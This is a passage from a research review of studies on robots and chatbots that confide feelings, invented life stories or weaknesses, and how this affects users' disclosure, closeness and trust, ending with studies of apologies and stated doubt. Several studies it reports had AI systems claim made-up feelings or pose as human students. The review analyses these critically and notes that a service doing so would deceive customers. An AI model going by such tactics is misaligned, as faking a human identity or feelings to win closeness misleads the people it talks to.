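Some students did confide in return. After the tutor said it was lonely and had few friends, one replied, "Well, I don't have many friends either." Others gave curt answers. Martelaro and colleagues suspect that some students found the confessions unbelievable or too intimate for a first meeting. If the same line makes some students open up and others withdraw, an average can obscure both reactions. But the researchers add that curt answers may have been no more common with the vulnerable tutor than with the factual one.

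Learning by example could also explain the replies that did match. The tutor's vulnerable lines mention worry, stress and embarrassment, and its questions are about the same feelings. A student who has just heard about the robot's stress knows what sort of answer the next question calls for, and could give it without feeling any obligation to the robot. Researchers could test this with a robot that talks about somebody else's stress.

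### The robot's stress or somebody else's

Ling and Björling built that robot. They had 36 university students talk with a soft, felt-covered robot with a tablet for a face, again run by a hidden operator. It asked everyone about their age, hometown, hobbies and recent stress, and disclosed something before each question. With a third of the students, it spoke of its own emotions, describing a busy period by saying, "I felt like I had too much on my plate." With another third, it attributed the same feelings to people it had talked to. With the rest, it gave a technical account in which its battery overheated and its system crashed. The three scripts were almost identical in length.

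Students said an average of 264 words to the emotional robot, 225 to the one that talked about other people and 168 to the technical one. This order fits the idea that emotional disclosures draw people out, but individual students said between 31 and 1,029 words. With 12 students per version, differences this large between the averages could easily arise by chance (p = 0.37). The depth of what students said did not differ significantly either, though the depth score adds little because it closely tracked word count (a correlation of 0.94).

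Ling and Björling also asked students which kind of disclosure they had heard, and 44% got it wrong. Only 4 of the 12 with the emotional robot recognised that it had talked about its own emotions, while 5 thought it had given technical information. Four students with the technical robot thought it had talked about its emotions. Its script, about a battery fault, did say that the system "was overwhelmed", which may have misled them. Even so, designers can't assume that people will recognise the kind of disclosure a script is meant to convey.

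The students under the most stress said the least to the robot and gave it lower ratings. This is only a correlation, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a confiding robot will reach people who are struggling.

Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, report better results with text. Their chatbot shared its own worries before asking students about theirs, while a control chatbot used the same questionnaire without sharing any. Students who talked with the disclosing chatbot named their sources of stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping. A concrete answer, such as naming a particular exam, isn't necessarily more intimate than a general one, but it is more useful to someone who wants to help.

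Showing weakness can also help a robot hold people's attention. In *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2019) had 181 people check in with a robot playing a medical receptionist. When it said that it was a little nervous and sometimes forgot things, people looked at it for longer than at a neutral version, and more of them laughed. People also looked longer at a robot that leaned forward while they spoke. The participants followed a script, so they had no chance to confide in the robot.

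### Children at home, in a museum and at school

Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Better Data from AI Users*, put small robots with animal faces into Korean homes. They wanted children who spend a lot of time at home alone to say more about their thoughts and feelings, partly so that parents could know how they were doing and partly because AI services need good voice data. The robots based their conversation on sensor readings. In one version, if the room was cold, a rabbit-faced robot might say it was afraid of catching a cold and ask, "How cold do you think Bunny is?" In another, it might talk about the child, saying that they seemed to be shivering and asking how cold they were. A third version did both. In the control condition, the robot played a short news clip.

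Every child tried all four versions, about ten times each. Twelve of the 25 children in the analysis had one robot at home, and 13 had three in different rooms. These are the averages across both groups, with the self-ratings on seven-point scales:

| What the robot talked about | Length of child's reply (characters) | Self-rated amount disclosed | Self-rated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The news | 19 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
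| Itself | 23 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| The child | 25 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Itself and the child | 36 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Children gave longer replies, and felt they had disclosed more, when the robot talked about itself than when it played the news. But only the robot's remarks about itself ended with a question for the child. The question was about the rabbit, and a child could answer it by guessing how cold a rabbit is, without revealing anything personal.

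The last two rows make a fairer comparison, because in both the robot talked about the child and asked a question. When the robot also talked about itself, the replies were 44% longer, but the children's ratings of amount and depth did not change. Both ratings rose far more when the robot talked about the child than when it talked about itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot that does both may seem chatty and uninterested in listening. The sample is small, and Lee and colleagues excluded another six children whom they judged distracted or uninterested, so the result needs to be replicated.

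The largest of the experiments with children varied the robot's questions separately from its disclosures. At a science museum in Amsterdam, van Straten and colleagues had 293 children aged 7 to 10 read eight questions to a NAO robot, such as how old it was. In its answers, the robot either described itself or disclosed a mechanical weakness. When asked its age, the descriptive robot said that "there will of course be newer robots, but no younger ones", while the disclosing robot said "If I begin to malfunction, the researchers will replace me by a newer robot". The disclosing robot also told children that it didn't usually talk about such things. In both conditions, the robot asked half of the children four questions in return, for example about their favourite sport.

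Being asked questions raised children's trust in the robot from 3.85 to 4.09 on a five-point scale (p = 0.003) and strengthened their belief that it understood how they thought. The robot's disclosures did not significantly raise any of the five outcomes tested. Average trust was 3.98 with the disclosing robot and 3.97 with the descriptive one. With this many children, the experiment would probably have detected an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation, and the increase in the circuit-tutor experiment was about two thirds. Children did think the disclosing robot understood their feelings less well (3.25 against 3.45), but with five outcomes tested, this result (p = 0.044) may be due to chance. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the robot may have shared too much too soon and failed to detect that the children were uncomfortable.

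None of the children told the robot anything private. They had little reason to, since the robot asked only about neutral matters such as a favourite colour, and their families could stay in the room. The experiment can't show whether children would confide in a robot that invited them to, but a few minutes of the robot's confessions didn't lead these children to confide unasked. Some also didn't believe the robot's claim that it was sharing a special confidence with them, pointing out that many other children were taking part in the same experiment.

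A robot can get children to say more by agreeing with them. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Getting acquainted*, had a NAO robot ask 30 schoolchildren about their favourite things, such as pets and sports. It answered every reply with an anecdote from its invented life. One version always said that the child's favourite was its favourite too. The other never said so, and about one time in five it preferred something else. The researchers expected children to say more to the robot with its own tastes, but the children made a median of 13 statements to the one that always agreed and 10 to the other (p = 0.003). They also felt more similar to the robot that agreed. Both versions told stories about themselves, so self-disclosure alone can't explain the difference. The number of statements is also a poor measure of intimacy, because a child who said they liked football and tennis scored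 two.

### The robot arm that shared less and heard more

In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a simulated factory. Fifty people, mostly from a university, each sat beside an industrial robot arm for about 17 minutes and sorted plastic pipe fittings while the arm sorted pipes. The arm could hold a conversation using the language model GPT-4o, without a hidden operator choosing its words, and it always opened by asking how the person's day was going.

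Half of the participants got the high-disclosure version, in which an extra step in the software rewrote the arm's replies to include an experience from a prepared list. These experiences were fictional and written as summaries of earlier conversations with other people. The low-disclosure version had a less detailed persona and instructions to share little, but it still disclosed something in about 17% of its remarks, compared with 46% for the high-disclosure version. Highly personal remarks were rare in both, at 1% and 7% respectively.

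People talked about as much with either version, but disclosed less to the high-disclosure arm. Raters scored each participant's remarks as no, low or high disclosure. In a statistical model, the odds of a remark reaching a higher level were about 37% lower with the high-disclosure arm (a coefficient of −0.46 on a log-odds scale, p = 0.042). People also rated their own disclosure lower with that arm, and rated the arm worse on teamwork and coordination.

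The model also separated direct replies to the arm from remarks that people volunteered. Replies had about five times the odds of reaching a higher level of disclosure, and this advantage was larger with the high-disclosure arm, by 0.45. If volunteered remarks were the baseline, as is common in such models, the effect of the high-disclosure arm on replies is

$$-0.46 + 0.45 = -0.01,$$

which is practically nothing. On that reading, people answered both arms equally openly and volunteered less to the one that talked about its experiences. Pineda and colleagues don't state the coding in the article, and under another common scheme a smaller difference would remain on replies as well. Their own description fits either version: people with the high-disclosure arm rarely opened up spontaneously but did so when it prompted them.

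Experience with robots also mattered, but it isn't clear in which direction. Pineda and colleagues write that people who had worked in teams with robots disclosed less in the high-disclosure arm. In their table, which uses that arm as the baseline, people with average experience rated their own disclosure 0.94 points higher in the low-disclosure arm. That difference changes by −1.84 points for each standard deviation of extra experience. People one standard deviation above average would therefore have disclosed 0.90 points more in the *high*-disclosure arm, which contradicts the text. If the sign is wrong, they would have disclosed 2.78 points more in the low-disclosure arm. Either the table's labels or the interpretation must be wrong. Until that is settled, designers shouldn't rely on the article's advice to tone down a robot's persona for experienced users.

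Pineda and colleagues suggest that the reversal may have occurred because an arm built for factory work is an implausible confidant, or because people did not accept its invented experiences as disclosure. In interviews, one person said that the arm passed on things other people had told it but ran out of details when asked for more. Another, who had talked with the arm that shared more, complained, "before expecting me to share, I would expect it to share", so the extra disclosures had evidently not registered. Someone with the low-disclosure arm ignored its questions about hobbies and favourite colours because they "didn't feel genuine" coming from a machine that has neither.

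The third explanation is privacy. If a robot arm recounts its conversations with other people, the listener has good reason to expect that it will repeat this one too. One participant expected this ("it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on") and stopped talking to it. This explanation seems the most convincing of the three, because it explains why people volunteered less, although they could hardly avoid answering direct questions. But the interviews only weakly support any of the three. The participant who stopped talking was also the one who complained that the arm hadn't shared, and one other person made several of the remaining complaints.

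The student experiment on stress is also some evidence against the privacy explanation. When Ling and Björling's robot talked about other people's troubles, several students said this made them comfortable, and one liked knowing that others had talked to it before. Perhaps stories about anonymous strangers are reassuring, while stories about fellow workers sound like gossip that could reach the boss.

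### Why the results disagree

Pineda and colleagues write that their results contradict earlier research, but the experiments gave people different things to reciprocate. Moon's computer shared facts about itself, the circuit tutor expressed feelings, and the robot arm told stories about conversations that never took place. People might feel they owe something in return when a machine confides something of its own, but they have a less obvious reason to feel this when it repeats someone else's confidence.

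The comparison conditions also differed. Moon compared disclosure with no disclosure. The circuit tutor was compared with one that stated facts about itself, and in the other experiment the low-disclosure condition still included small disclosures, so both of these experiments measured the effect of disclosing more, or differently. A little disclosure could help and a lot could do harm, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

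It also matters whether a question comes straight after the disclosure. Moon's computer and the robot in the stress experiment always followed a disclosure with a question, and the circuit tutor often did. A remark about stress may make the next question seem less intrusive, or show what kind of answer is welcome, without making people want to volunteer anything later. That would fit the robot arm's results, where the gap was mostly in what people volunteered. Someone who wants a machine to learn about its user has better evidence for having it ask questions than for having it disclose, because questions have the more consistent record in these studies. They raised children's trust in Amsterdam, and in the Korean homes, talking about the child and then asking how the child felt did more than talking about the robot.

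Older machines were also harder to question. A recorded line about loneliness can be touching if the conversation then moves on, as it did with the circuit tutor. People can ask a language model what happened next, but the robot arm had only summaries of its invented past to draw on. A system with a more detailed past could answer such questions better, but its untruths would also be more elaborate.

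The setting could matter just as much. People came to the stress experiment to talk, but for those working beside the robot arm, talking was a diversion from sorting pipe fittings. One of these workers worried about what would happen if a boss could access the conversations.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The circuit-tutor transcript result (p = 0.12) comes from 61 people, and the robot arm's main result (p = 0.042) comes from 50. A larger repeat of either study might well find no difference.

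## How depth, appearance and knowing it is a machine change the effect

In most experiments on confiding machines, people knew they were talking to a machine, and it looked the same whatever it confided. Two experiments published in 2026 changed these conditions. One varied how much an AI counsellor talked about feelings and whether the picture beside its messages showed a woman or a robotic device. In the other, people exchanged personal answers with a partner that the researchers described, sometimes falsely, as a person or an AI.

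### A counsellor with two faces

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which 193 Korean university students had a first session with Cure, a text-chat AI counsellor. The session covered academic stress, relationships and time management. The researchers scripted both sides of the conversation, so students replied by clicking prewritten answers. All the students knew Cure was an AI, but about half saw a stock photograph of a woman and the rest saw a faceless robotic device.

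Cure spoke about the same troubles in three ways. With no disclosure, it stated them as facts: "In many cases, people report struggling to move forward because of high expectations." With low disclosure, it attributed them to students it had counselled, adding, "They told me they felt overwhelmed and frustrated." With high disclosure, it described them as its own: "I have also felt held back by high expectations."

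Students then rated Cure on seven-point scales. These are the averages, adjusted for what the students already believed about the minds of AI counsellors:

| Rating | Robotic picture: none | Low | High | Woman's photograph: none | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Social presence | 2.76 | 3.45 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| Trust | 4.12 | 4.37 | 3.60 | 3.19 | 3.83 | 4.26 |
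| Authenticity | 3.89 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 2.88 | 3.47 | 3.86 |

With the robotic picture, intimacy rose by almost a point when Cure passed on other students' feelings (p = 0.002), but most of that gain disappeared when Cure claimed the feelings as its own (p = 0.015). Social presence, the sense of being with someone, showed the same pattern. With the photograph, intimacy was highest when Cure claimed the feelings as its own. Trust and authenticity changed in similar directions, but with the robotic picture none of the differences between levels was significant. The trust questions were about Cure's skill as a counsellor, so they measured trust in its performance rather than in its goodwill.

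The highest ratings with the two pictures were about equal. Intimacy reached 4.21 with the robotic device and 4.11 with the photograph, and trust reached 4.37 and 4.26. A human face combined with a claim to human feelings did not produce higher ratings than a robotic device that talked about other people.

The label "low disclosure" is slightly misleading, because in that middle condition Cure described feelings just as painful as in the high condition, but they belonged to someone else. Jang and colleagues did this to keep the educational content the same, and they acknowledge that it changed whose experience Cure was describing as well as the depth. Their result may therefore have little to do with depth. Students may accept a machine that reports what people have told it and reject one that says it has been through the same thing. Cure had not counselled anyone, so both claims were invented,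 but a working counselling system could make the first one truthfully. The robot arm that passed on other people's stories got a worse reception, though its listeners were at work and had reason to worry about who would hear their own stories.

The peak also depends on the condition with the most troublesome data, low disclosure from the robotic counsellor. Jang and colleagues removed 21 of the 52 people in this group who had passed the attention check. An unusual number of responses had arrived within a short period, and the people removed differed from the rest of the sample even before the session. Removing them seems reasonable, but the researchers had not preregistered their plans. They also analysed the data with these people included, but a new sample would be more reassuring.

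Students could answer Cure only with the buttons, so the experiment could not test whether they would confide in it. Their ratings show only how they judged a machine that confides.

Studies that did measure disclosure have conflicting results on appearance. In an experiment summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people talked with a chatbot represented by a small photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle, and the human-like image increased disclosure. But the review *From robots to chatbots* (2025) lists a study of a counselling chatbot in which people disclosed less when it had a visual cue. Many chatbots have no face, a case Jang and colleagues did not test.

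### Why a claim to feel might put people off

Jang and colleagues explain the drop with research on mind perception, the study of what kinds of mind people see in others. People judge minds on two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger or fear. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that people see some mind in AI systems, but less experience than agency. People expect a machine to make plans, but a machine that says it was hurt is claiming a capacity that many people think only living things can have.

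The uncanny valley is the idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and start to make people uneasy. The usual explanation is the robots' appearance. Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed instead that the unease comes from seeing a machine as able to feel. In one of their experiments, people found a computer more unnerving when the researchers described it as able to feel hunger and fear than when they described it as able only to plan and act, although it looked the same. Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) reasoned that robots would seem less uncanny if people saw less feeling in them, and their results supported this.

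MacDorman (2024) disputes how much perceived experience matters. In his meta-regression, which relates effect sizes across many studies to features of those studies, appearance often affected eeriness more than described feelings did. Written descriptions had a negligible effect when people could also see the machine. He still expects mind perception to matter for AI without a body.

The experiment with Cure can't settle this dispute, because Jang and colleagues did not ask whether students found it eerie. Its results also pose a problem for a simple version of the mind-perception account. Students knew Cure was an AI whichever picture they saw, so a belief that machines can't feel should have counted against it equally in both cases. The photograph must have changed which expectations they applied.

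Jang and colleagues did test whether anthropomorphism could explain the difference. Students rated Cure on five pairs of words, including "fake" and "natural", and "machine-like" and "human-like". With the robotic picture, the step from low to high disclosure lowered this score by 0.98 points. With the photograph, the score hardly changed. Across all students, each additional point on the score went with 0.57 more points of intimacy and 0.71 more points of trust. Multiplying the two steps gives the part of the drop that could have come about because Cure seemed less human:

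$$-0.98 \times 0.57 \approx -0.56 \ \text{(intimacy)}, \qquad -0.98 \times 0.71 \approx -0.70 \ \text{(trust)}.$$

Statisticians call this moderated mediation. The effect passes through an intermediate step (mediation), and the size of that step depends on another factor, in this case the picture (moderation).

By this calculation, anthropomorphism explains only part of the difference between the two pictures. Moving from low to high disclosure lowered intimacy by 0.76 points with the robotic picture and raised it by 0.76 with the photograph, a difference of 1.52 points. Anthropomorphism accounts for 0.60 of those points, or about two fifths, and for about three fifths of the difference in trust. Students also gave all these ratings in one sitting, so feeling close to Cure could have made it seem more human, rather than the other way round.

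Oddly, Cure seemed less human after claiming human feelings. When 41 other people read the three scripts, they attributed the most experience to Cure in the one where it claimed the feelings, as the mind-perception account predicts. The students may not have believed the claim. One of the five word pairs was "fake" and "natural", and a counsellor that looks like a device and says that high expectations once held it back could easily sound fake. They did not find its remarks inappropriate, since those ratings stayed between 2.4 and 2.8 in every condition. Disbelief and unease would call for different remedies, because a more convincing script might reduce disbelief but increase unease.

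### Fictional students and real ones

If people reject a machine's confidences because it is a machine, they might welcome the same confidences from a partner they believe is human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 492 students in Germany, using a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure. Each student answered eight questions, reading their partner's answer to the same question after each one. Some got small talk, such as their favourite season, and others got deep questions, such as what they would change about their upbringing.

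The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, but random pauses added by the software helped make the partner seem to be online at the same time. Some answers came from students in a laboratory. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had asked in a single sentence to invent six students aged 25 and answer as each of them. No partner could respond to anything the participant wrote.

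In the first of two experiments, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. They rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. After deep questions, closeness averaged 4.48 with the language model's answers and 3.85 with the real students' answers (p = 0.028), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, it averaged 3.82 with the model's answers and 4.33 with the students', but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091).

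Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to greater self-disclosure, which they measured with a program that calculates the share of words about oneself, emotions and social life. On the deep questions, the model's answers scored 38.0 and the real students' scored 32.3.

Some of the answers fit this explanation. Kleinert and colleagues published all the answers in a supplement, where each invented student shares a name with a real one. Asked when she last cried, the invented Anna described telling her mother about a breakup. The real Anna wrote, "I generally don't cry in front of other people," and guessed it had been six or seven months.

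On other questions, the real students seem to reveal more. The invented Sarah wished she had spent more time in nature as a child, while the real Sarah wished both her parents had gone to therapy before having children. The invented Thomas treasured the memory of climbing Kilimanjaro, and the real Thomas treasured a visit to his dying grandfather. Counting words misses this difference, because a sentence like "I love nature" contains a word about oneself and a word about emotion but tells a stranger very little. Human raters who didn't know who had written the answers could check whether the model disclosed more.

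People felt closer to partners with higher scores, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and combines answers from both kinds of partner. If the model's answers also differed in other ways that people liked, such as being more tidily written, the correlation could reflect those differences too. Only 12 partners, six of each kind, answered the deep questions.

Participants disclosed slightly more in return. Their answers scored 34.8 with the model's characters and 33.3 with the real students (p = 0.049), a difference of 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 points between the partners themselves. Participants wrote about the same amount in both cases. They answered each question before they saw the partner's answer, so a confession could influence only their later answers. This makes simple copying a less likely explanation, but the effect is small and only just reaches the usual threshold for significance.

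### What the AI label takes away

The second experiment used only the deep questions. Kleinert and colleagues analysed the ratings of another 170 people, whom they had told that their partner was an AI, and compared them with those of the 164 from the first experiment who had answered the same questions. Half of the new group read the language model's answers, and the other half read real students' answers under a false AI label. The averages in the last column of this table follow from the published totals and group sizes:

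| Who wrote the partner's answers | Closeness when told it was a person | Closeness when told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4.48 | 3.74 |
| Real students | 3.85 | 3.69 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 (p = 0.028), about a quarter of a standard deviation. The article's title says that AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", and the averages fit that claim. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over humans was not significant (p = 0.155), so the evidence for "only" is weaker than the title suggests.

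People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote about 8% less (182 words against 198), but both groups had a self-disclosure score of 34.1. Since the score is a share of all words, people who thought they were writing to an AI probably revealed slightly less in total, but their answers were just as personal word for word.

Closeness still rose during the exchange when people knew their partner was an AI, by 1.03 points compared with 1.21 for those who believed their partner was human. In the first experiment, closeness also rose by about a point after small talk. Deep questions did not produce more closeness than small talk overall (4.17 against 4.06), unlike in the original Fast Friends experiments, where pairs met in person. Perhaps any friendly exchange of answers raises closeness, whether or not anyone confides.

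The finding is hard to apply because the highest closeness score depended on inventing a human life for the model and telling participants it was a person. Kleinert and colleagues debriefed their participants by email afterwards, but a commercial service that used this method would be deceiving its customers. When the model was truthfully labelled, its answers to deep questions produced about as much closeness (3.74) as its small talk did when people thought it was human (3.82).

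Even participants whom the researchers had correctly told to expect an AI then read, "I am Anna, 25 years old, and I study law". The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an AI that poses as a student, whether or not they know it is an AI, but not how they would respond to one that talks about itself as an AI.

A much smaller experiment found that a label can also affect disclosure. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced one chatbot as a human and another as a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, the two used the same language, and the 22 adults who talked with both disclosed more to the supposed human. Talking with both in turn may have drawn people's attention to the label in a way that talking with only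 one would not.

### Confiding under an honest label

An invented life can work to some extent even when people have good reason to know it is invented. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which 170 people talked with a chatbot about their worries about work. One version said nothing about itself. Another could add brief remarks such as "I've felt that too". For the third, a language model wrote five characters who had faced the user's own problem, and the user chose one to talk with. One such character was a computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. The questionnaire afterwards called the partner a "virtual agent".

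The brief remarks improved rapport only modestly compared with saying nothing. The tailored characters improved it more clearly, especially in how relevant the conversation felt. But people chose their own character, which may have raised the ratings. The character's story also explained how it had overcome the problem, so it included advice as well as a personal disclosure.

Oh and colleagues also used a language model to judge how often people replied with a deep disclosure. People did so 62% of the time after the character had made one, 25% of the time after its other remarks, and 38% of the time with the chatbot that said nothing about itself. The character's disclosures may therefore have affected the timing of people's disclosures more than their total amount. The comparison between the character's deep disclosures and its other remarks was also not randomised, since the character may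 have confided mostly when the conversation had already become personal.

AI characters can also keep people talking by mentioning an invented social life. In a field experiment on a South Korean platform for chatting with AI characters, Jeong and Jung (*AI with Friends?*, 2025) randomly assigned several thousand users to receive messages that mentioned the character's acquaintance, friend or close friend. Their preliminary results suggest that these mentions increased engagement, mainly among users who replied at all, and that mentioning a close friend did not consistently work better than mentioning a more distant one. However, engagement on an entertainment platform is a poor guide to whether people confide.

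An AI can also express feelings without a life story. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people talked with chatbots they knew to be AI. For 57 of them, the researchers varied how far the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings (affective empathy) and how far it seemed to understand them (cognitive empathy). Seeming to share feelings made the chatbot appear more human and closer to the user but did not raise trust. Seeming to understand them raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The chatbot seemed about as human with a medium amount of shared feeling as with the maximum, so there was no sign of the drop seen with Cure. But a chatbot that sympathizes with a user's troubles is claiming less than one that says it has had such troubles itself.

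Presenting an AI as a companion may reduce trust in its performance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video describing language models as companions trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched one describing them as tools (4.31 versus 4.77).

Some people like confiding in a machine because it isn't human. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) reports a survey in which deep disclosure to AI was more common among people who saw it as non-human and also felt that it followed their thinking. The article acknowledges that people may have come to see AI this way after confiding in it a lot. If these perceptions do encourage disclosure, a chatbot that claims human feelings could put off people who chose it because it isn't human.

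In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot presented itself as either a stranger or a familiar partner and asked participants for facts in one session and feelings in another. Some participants said they were more willing to disclose because they thought the chatbot could really feel. Others preferred an obviously non-human partner with obviously simulated emotions because they felt less at risk of being judged.

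The two chatbots in that experiment differed in how well they claimed to know the user, not in whether they admitted weakness. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an openly artificial system that confides only weaknesses an AI can actually have. Such a system might tell a user that it can't remember last week's conversation and may be missing something important. The closest earlier test was at the Amsterdam museum, where a robot's remarks about malfunctioning and being replaced did not increase children's trust. But those children had just met the robot, and adults who talk to a chatbot every day might respond differently.

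## Admitted mistakes, stated doubt and requests for help: effects on trust and cooperation

Unlike its loneliness, a machine's weaknesses at its task are often real, and they matter to anyone who relies on it. A robot that fetches the wrong cup has made a mistake whether or not it apologises, and someone who learns that an answer is doubtful can check it before acting. Builders have a practical reason to make a machine admit mistakes, state doubt and ask for help, but each of these also reminds people that the machine may not be good at its job.

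### Mistakes, apologies and blame

Experiments on faulty robots seem to contradict each other. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people to a house where a robot acted as host. The robot worked properly for some of them and visibly malfunctioned for the others. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its earlier faults made little difference to whether they complied with odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a pot plant.

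In *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), 45 people answered a NAO robot's questions and followed its instructions to build things from LEGO. People whose robot made errors liked it more than did those whose robot made none, and didn't rate it as significantly less intelligent.

These findings are compatible if errors lower performance trust (confidence that the robot will do its task) without making people think worse of it in other ways. Liking is closer to interpersonal trust, but it isn't the same thing. Someone can like a clumsy robot and still not trust it to carry hot soup. The orange juice request complicates this explanation because people complied with a robot they said they didn't trust. They may have trusted the experimenters to replace the plant.

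Both experiments compared a faulty robot with a flawless one, so they concern making mistakes more than admitting them. Kaniarasu and Steinfeld came closer to testing admission, reporting that people trusted a robot more when it blamed itself than when it blamed others. This doesn't establish that self-blame increases trust, because blaming others may have reduced it. A robot that didn't mention blame would be a better comparison.

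Apologies can limit the damage from an error. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) asked 317 people online to judge scenarios in which a service robot made a mistake. The mistake badly hurt their opinion of the robot and the service, but less so if the robot had warned of its limits or made amends afterwards. People who cared about their relationship with a service provider responded best to an apology, while those who mainly wanted the service itself responded best to compensation.

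The timing of an apology may matter as much as its wording. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) ran a simulated office evacuation with 319 people and a robot that had already made a mistake. An apology straight after the mistake did not restore trust, but one given later, when the robot asked people to trust it again, did help. If the same holds for chatbots, one that gave a wrong train time would apologize when the user next asks about trains, though a result from a virtual evacuation may not carry over to that setting.

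In both studies, the apology repaired trust that an error had damaged. Neither gives reason to think that people end up trusting a machine that errs and apologises more than one that gets things right.

Warmth is also a poor substitute for competence. In the part of their chatbot experiment that varied these two qualities, with 58 people, Kadambi and colleagues found that raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth added only 0.6. Of the gain from competence, 2.0 points came between the lowest level and the middle one. If an admission made a chatbot seem to drop from the middle level to the lowest, no amount of warmth in the range they tested would make up for the lost trust. Warmth, but not competence, made the chatbot seem more human.

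The distinction between the two kinds of trust explains part of the conflict, but these experiments didn't test this explanation directly. A direct test would vary both whether a robot makes mistakes and whether it talks about its fallibility, then measure each kind of trust separately.

### A meta-analysis that is easy to misread

A search for a single number on vulnerability and trust in robots will probably lead to the meta-analysis by McKenna and colleagues. It pools 36 effects from 21 studies, which average 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.33 without four outliers. Each effect compares whatever the original researchers varied, such as a robot's voice, its gaze or how fairly it shared money in a game. McKenna and colleagues coded the *user's* vulnerability, so the average does not measure the effect of a robot showing vulnerability.

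Only two of the 36 effects, from the circuit tutor (0.64) and the Yale railway game (0.81), compare a vulnerable script with a neutral one. Both are well above the average, but the tutor's gain in trust was on three questions that the researchers picked after seeing the scores. The railway figure is hard to reconcile with the players' almost identical ratings of psychological safety.

McKenna and colleagues also grouped the effects by what made the user vulnerable. The average effect was 0.49 where people relied on a robot of uncertain competence, 0.26 where the robot asked for personal information and 0.13 where people were close to a large robot. Only the first was clearly above zero, so they advise builders to concentrate on performance. The advice is sensible, but the data barely support it, because the categories did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.53). The range they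 give for what a new study might find, −0.12 to 0.78, also includes zero.

### What "I'm not sure" does

An apology comes after the error, when the user may already have acted on it. Stated doubt comes early enough to be useful.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI system. The researchers adapted these from real answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023, choosing them so that half were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

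| Outcome | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance. Neither changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, on a scale covering its ability, benevolence and integrity, but first-person doubt made them less keen to use it. A company that measures success by how many users return could therefore conclude that admitting doubt is bad for business, even though its users make fewer mistakes.

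Kim and colleagues placed expressions of doubt at random. "I'm not sure" was as likely to come before a right answer as a wrong one, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers to distrust. It still helped, probably because the system was so unreliable that almost any extra caution was useful.

A better system could turn the benefit into a loss. In the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions that the AI got wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions that it got right. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right a fraction $a$ of the time, random doubt would stop helping when

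$$8.4\,(1-a) = 3.0\,a, \qquad a \approx 0.74.$$

First-person doubt would do more harm than good in a system that is more than 74% accurate. For impersonal doubt, the break-even point is about 57%. These figures are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis and people might react differently to a system they knew to be good. But current assistants are right far more than half the time on many kinds of question, so a builder can't cite this experiment as a reason to add hedges throughout an assistant's answers.

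Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen the system express doubt why it had done so. Most (102) took the doubt at face value, saying that the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected a strategy, such as trying "to appear more human" or avoiding liability.

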